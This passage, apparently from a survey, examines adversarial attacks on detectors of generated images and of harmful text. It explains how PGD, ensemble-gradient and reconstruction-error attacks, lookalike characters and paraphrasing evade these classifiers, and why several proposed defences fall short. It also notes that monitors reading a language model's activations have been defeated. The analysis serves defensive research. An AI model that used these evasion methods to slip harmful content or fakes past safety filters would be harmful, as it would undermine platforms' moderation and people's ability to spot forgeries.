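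With adversarial training, the system rejects 32.2% of clean images, so its robust accuracy with rejection at a distance of 0.5 is at most 67.8%. That is plausible under the reduction. The best model in Bunzel's survey reaches 87.3% at the same distance under AutoAttack without rejecting any images, although it is much larger than a VGG16.

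## Detectors of generated images and harmful text

Neither adversarial training nor robust classifier design transfers easily to detecting generated images or harmful text. Most of the image results so far come from classifiers that identify the object in a picture. A detector of generated images must instead find traces of the software that made the picture, whatever the picture shows. These traces are often too faint to see, and small changes can erase them. With harmful text, an attacker can replace almost every word and still convey the same threat.

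### Seven image detectors

Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, attacked seven detectors of generated images and released the altered images as a benchmark. They took 4,800 photographs and generated an image from each photograph's caption with each of four generators, three of which were versions of Stable Diffusion. The white-box tests used ten-step PGD on 1,000 photographs and 4,000 generated images.

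Four of the seven detectors performed so poorly on unaltered images that Eddoubi and colleagues retrained them. The published version of the oldest, which was trained on images from a single early generator, had an AUC of 0.46 on unaltered images, slightly worse than guessing. Retraining it on images from the four generators raised its AUC to 0.99.

The table gives AUCs. In the transfer columns, the attacker had the weights of the other six detectors but not the target's. Several detectors extract features with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.

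| Detector | Unaltered | White-box, 16/255 | White-box, 32/255 | Transfer, 16/255 | Transfer, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| ResNet-50, no early downsampling | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| ResNet-50 on 9 × 9 patches | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| CLIP, trained on reconstructions | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
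| CLIP with a linear classifier | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| CLIP with intermediate layers | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

An AUC of zero means that every altered photograph scored as more suspicious than every altered generated image. This is easier to achieve when the attack alters both kinds of image, as it did here. Suppose a photograph scores 0.1 and a generated image 0.9, and the attack can move any score by 0.45. Attacking both raises the photograph to 0.55 and lowers the generated image to 0.45, which reverses their order. A forger who alters only the generated image also lowers it to 0.45, which evades a threshold of 0.5 but still ranks above the photograph's 0.1. The white-box AUCs therefore overstate how much such a forger changes the ranking, though not necessarily how many fakes go undetected.

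Attacks also worked with a smaller budget of 8/255, where no detector had a white-box AUC above 0.03. This is more worrying than the results at 16/255 and 32/255, because Eddoubi and colleagues measured clear structural changes to the pictures at those budgets and don't claim that the changes are invisible.

The last row of the table shows two of the warning signs of a failing attack. The white-box AUC rose from 0.03 at 8/255 to 0.07 at 32/255, and at 32/255 the transfer attack did better than the white-box one. Since the detector's AUC was already close to zero, a stronger attack would change little.

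### How far the attacks transfer

An attack on one detector mostly worked on others with a similar architecture. At 16/255, images made to fool any one of the three CLIP-based detectors lowered the AUC of the other two to 0.20 or less, but left the first two ResNet detectors at 0.93 or more. Attacks on either of those ResNets nearly destroyed the other's rankings, but left the CLIP detector that uses a linear classifier with an AUC of 0.82 or more.

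Running one detector of each kind may not protect a defender, because an attacker can average the losses of several detectors and follow the gradient of the average. The benchmark's images come from this attack, which lowered the AUC of every detector left out of the average, whatever its architecture. Random noise of the same size lowered AUC by only 10–16% of its original value, compared with 65–87% for the attack, so noise alone does not explain the drop.

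The released images also lowered the AUC of nine further detectors that were not used to make them. At 16/255, AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.34 for DDA and from 0.78 to 0.15 for OmniAID, both recent detectors. Three simple classifiers built on general-purpose vision networks lost only 13–15%, about as much as the original seven lost to random noise. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the attacker never used their weights. Eddoubi and colleagues therefore treat the benchmark as a test that can show that a detector is fragile but not that it is robust.

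A small test also covered two commercial services, using 50 generated images and 50 photographs. Sightengine caught 66% of the unaltered generated images and none of the altered ones. HIVE caught 60% of the unaltered images and 44% of the altered ones. Neither service flagged any of the photographs.

Saving these images as JPEGs at quality 75 reduced the CLIP-based detectors' loss of AUC at 16/255 from 87–98% to 45–67%, but helped most of the other detectors much less. The attack did not account for compression. An attacker who knew about the compression could average the gradient over many random compressions, as in other attacks on randomised defences, though Eddoubi and colleagues expect the resulting images to transfer less well.

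### Traces smaller than the budget

RAID includes no adversarially trained detector, so its results don't show how much such training would help. Adversarial training might reduce accuracy more in detecting generated images than in object recognition, because the signals that best identify generated images may be smaller than the changes an attacker is allowed to make.

Suppose a generator leaves a fixed pattern that shifts each of the 196,608 colour values in a 256 × 256 image up or down by one step out of 255. Each value otherwise varies independently, with a standard deviation of about 20 steps. A detector that multiplies each value's deviation by the sign of the pattern and averages the results gets about 0 for a photograph and about 1 for a generated image. That average has a standard deviation of 20/√196,608, or 0.045, so the two groups are 22 standard deviations apart and the detector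 is almost never wrong.

An attacker who knows the pattern can subtract it by changing each value by one step, which leaves nothing for any detector to find, however it was trained. With a budget of 8/255, adversarial training could only teach the network to ignore the pattern and look for something larger. Tsipras and colleagues described this situation, in which there are thousands of weak features and perhaps no strong one.

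Object classifiers can rely on larger features, such as the outline of a dog, which survives a change of eight steps per pixel value. Generated images used to have such large features too. Early detectors looked for irises of different colours or pupils with irregular shapes, but Eddoubi and colleagues note that these flaws are becoming less likely. If so, a robust detector has less evidence to use as generators improve, even while an ordinary detector remains accurate.

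The attack budget in adversarial training covers small changes to known images, but not images from generators left out of training. Eddoubi and colleagues tested the seven detectors that had no special defence on images from 11 additional generators. Average AUC on unaltered images ranged from 0.74 to 0.99, so several detectors worked well on the new generators, but the transfer attack at 16/255 lowered it to between 0.02 and 0.46. Assessing an adversarially trained detector would require the same comparison under white-box attack, with the false positive rate at a fixed threshold, because photographs usually far outnumber fakes.

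### Detection by reconstruction error

Some detectors of generated images have no trained classifier for an attacker to target. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) tested whether this makes reconstruction-based detection more robust.

Many generators first produce a compressed description of a picture, called a latent, and a decoder then turns the latent into pixels. The matching encoder turns pixels back into a latent, and the pair is called an autoencoder. AEROBLADE, the simplest of the three detectors in the study, passes an image x through the encoder E and the decoder D and measures how much it changes:

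error = d(x, D(E(x)))

Here d is LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two pictures look. A generated image came out of the autoencoder's own decoder, so the autoencoder usually reproduces it closely, while a photograph changes more. The detector therefore treats a low error as a sign that the image is generated.

The other two detectors correct for plain backgrounds, which autoencoders reproduce easily in both real and generated images. HFI subtracts the error of a blurred copy, and RDD also compares the image with a rotated copy. If the defender doesn't know which generator to expect, each detector can try several autoencoders and use the lowest error.

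The weakness of this principle is that an attacker can make a fake look more like a photograph by raising the reconstruction error, and almost anything that the autoencoder can't reproduce will raise it. Designers of monotone malware detectors, by contrast, choose features so that easy changes make a file look more suspicious.

Demchenko and colleagues tried two attacks, each with 20 steps of PGD. One moves the latent as far as possible from its original value by maximising the length of E(x + δ) − E(x). The other maximises the LPIPS distance between the altered image and its reconstruction. Neither requires the attacker to know which detector the defender uses. The autoencoders of open generators are public, so the attacker often has white-box access to them.

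The test used 100 photographs and 300 images generated by Midjourney, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and altered only the generated images. AUC generally fell to 0.5 or below at a perturbation budget of 3/255 or 4/255 for all three detectors, whichever autoencoder the attack used. The attack on reconstruction error was stronger than the attack on the latent but more visible. RDD withstood slightly larger budgets than HFI, and HFI withstood larger budgets than AEROBLADE.

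The same altered images evaded all three detectors, so the weakness isn't specific to one of them. The attacks also worked when the defender used a different autoencoder from the attacker's. Replacing LPIPS with the ordinary squared difference weakened the attack considerably, and it then failed against HFI and RDD when they used only the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2. However, an attacker who knows the detector would use LPIPS, so this exception offers little protection.

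Light JPEG compression slightly improved detection of the altered images, but stronger compression removed the benefit. A second component of RDD, which checks how well the generator's denoising network restores the latent, helped more. It recognised altered images better as the changes grew, because the images no longer resembled what the network usually processes. Adding this component considerably weakened the attack on the latent but had much less effect on the attack on reconstruction error.

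This is the closest thing to a defence in the study, which leaves developing effective defences to future work. The evidence comes from 100 Midjourney images, and neither attack targeted the extra component. An adaptive attacker would include that component in the attack's loss, as Carlini and Wagner did with add-on detectors of altered images.

### Why a norm ball doesn't fit text

A small ℓ∞ budget around an image gives a set of images that nearly all look the same, but text has no equivalent set. A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a vector, and a defender can define a small ball around that vector, but most points in the ball don't correspond to any word. An attacker must choose from a finite vocabulary, and the nearest other word may be far outside the ball.

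Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, measures text more directly. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i characters of one string and the first j of the other, then

D(i, j) = min( D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c )

where c is 0 if the two latest characters match and 1 if they don't. Starting from empty strings, where the distance is just the length of the other string, a computer can fill in a table of these values. Counting words instead of characters works the same way.

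Edit distance allows for insertions, unlike a position-by-position comparison. Adding an x to the front of "trash" shifts every letter by one place, so no positions match, but the edit distance is 1.

Edit distance doesn't measure meaning. "I want to kill you" becomes "I want to kiss you" with two substitutions. In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) reword the threat as "I would love to send you to heaven today", which is 22 characters longer and so needs at least 22 edits. If a detector flags the original threat and has a certificate for two character edits, it must also flag the harmless sentence, but the certificate doesn't cover the reworded threat.

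If the edits count words instead of characters, a single one can reverse the meaning, for instance when someone deletes the word "not".

### Certificates in edits

A Lipschitz bound needs only a distance between inputs, so for text, researchers can in principle replace ε with a number of edits. The layers of a network don't output strings, so the method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, which Brau and colleagues summarise, uses an extension of edit distance. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, L, then limits how much one edit can change the score.

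Suppose a detector has two layers with constants of 2 and 0.4, so L = 0.8, and a harmful message scores 2.9 above the threshold. The detector still flags the message after three edits, because they can lower the score by at most 2.4, but four edits could lower it by 3.2, enough to take it below the threshold. The certified radius is therefore three edits, the whole-number part of 2.9/0.8.

Such a certificate is useful against misspellings, but a paraphrase exceeds its radius after changing a few words. Also, most current harmful-text detectors are transformers, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

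Designers can get a stronger guarantee against some edits by undoing them before classification. According to Chai and colleagues, Aggarwal and Vishwakarma reduced a hate-speech detector's accuracy from 91.8% to 13.1% using invisible characters and lookalike letters from other alphabets. If the detector first deletes every invisible character and replaces every known lookalike with the ordinary letter, the original and altered messages become identical and receive the same score, however many characters the attacker changed. But the list of known lookalikes has to be complete, and this method doesn't protect against synonyms or new sentences.

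### Training against rewordings

Chai and colleagues compared several defences on three collections of posts, labelled for hate speech, rumours and extremist content. They used four attacks. DeepWordBug changes characters, TFAdjusted replaces words with synonyms, TREPAT rephrases passages with a language model, and ExplainDrive finds the features that most influence the detector and changes them at several levels.

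The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on the rumour collection, averaged over 20 repetitions. The single detectors all use BERT, a language model commonly used for classification, and the ensembles combine it with four related models.

| Defence | DeepWordBug | TFAdjusted | TREPAT | ExplainDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
| Adversarial training on word vectors | 56.3% | 57.1% | 43.6% | 72.1% |
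| Adversarial training on altered texts | 50.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 63.4% |
| Random synonym replacement | 47.3% | 47.2% | 45.4% | 61.4% |
| Language model cleans the text | 19.4% | 21.0% | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| LLM-SGA, one detector | 16.0% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| Adversarially trained ensemble (ARText) | 24.2% | 21.4% | 23.6% | 27.0% |
| LLM-SGA, five detectors | 12.1% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 19.7% |

The direct counterpart of the image method is adversarial training within a small region around each word's vector, and it made almost no difference. Training on actual altered texts worked better, but nearly two-thirds of the ExplainDrive attacks still succeeded. Rewording the input helped far more than either kind of training.

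Chai and colleagues propose LLM-SGA, which uses a language model to write N paraphrases of each message. The detector scores all N + 1 versions and averages the results. If an attacker has found an unusual wording that fools the detector, the paraphrases may still reveal the message as harmful.

They also derive a lower bound on the probability of a correct decision:

P(correct) ≥ 1 − σ² / ((N + 1)δ²)

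where σ is the standard deviation of the score across versions and δ is the distance between the average score and the threshold. With σ = 0.3, δ = 0.2 and nine new versions, the bound is 1 − 0.09/0.4, or 77.5%. More versions raise it further.

The bound doesn't certify robustness against an attacker, because the formula treats the scores as uncorrelated, while all the new versions come from the same message, which the attacker wrote. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average in the example is 0.0495 instead of 0.009. The bound then drops below zero and guarantees nothing, and adding more versions can't raise it above zero. The bound also assumes that the average score lies on the correct side of the threshold. An attacker could look for a euphemism that the language model preserves in every version, so that all of them pass.

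### What adversarial training adds

The full system, ARHOCD, adds adversarial training to the five-detector version. It gives less weight to rewordings on which the detectors disagree and to detectors whose scores vary a lot between rewordings. A small network then refines these weights. Training alternates between the detectors and the weighting network, using separate sets of attacked messages so that the weights don't favour detectors that have memorised their training data.

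Chai and colleagues trained the system on three of the attacks and kept ExplainDrive as a new one. These are the accuracies under attack on the rumour collection:

| Version | Attacks used in training | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| One detector (RoBERTa) | 78.9% | 69.2% |
| Five detectors, no adversarial training | 81.7% | 79.3% |
| Five detectors, only the detectors adversarially trained | 84.2% | 82.5% |
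| Full system | 85.6% | 82.9% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy by about four points in both tests, so some of its benefit carried over to an attack not used in training. Training the weighting network as well contributed a small part of that gain. Using five detectors instead of one helped much more against the new attack. However, the experiment appears to have tested every method on the same altered messages, prepared in advance. A text written to fool one model may not fool four others, so the ensemble's advantage could shrink against an attacker who targets all five.

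Chai and colleagues say their attacker knows the detector's details, but the attacks make little use of that knowledge. As described, none of the four uses gradients. TFAdjusted, for example, deletes each word in turn and measures how the prediction changes, which requires only the detector's output. The tests therefore fall short of a full white-box evaluation. An adaptive attacker would reword each candidate message many times and keep the one with the lowest average score across all five detectors. Averaging would also reduce the effect of randomness in the rewording. Informed attackers have also defeated some monitors that read a language model's internal activations.

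The defence also needs a lot of computation. For each message, a language model writes nine rewordings, and five detectors then classify the original and every rewording, which makes 50 classifications. A platform could reserve the defence for messages that a faster detector classifies with low confidence, but an attacker could then avoid the defence by making the faster detector classify a harmful message as harmless with high confidence.
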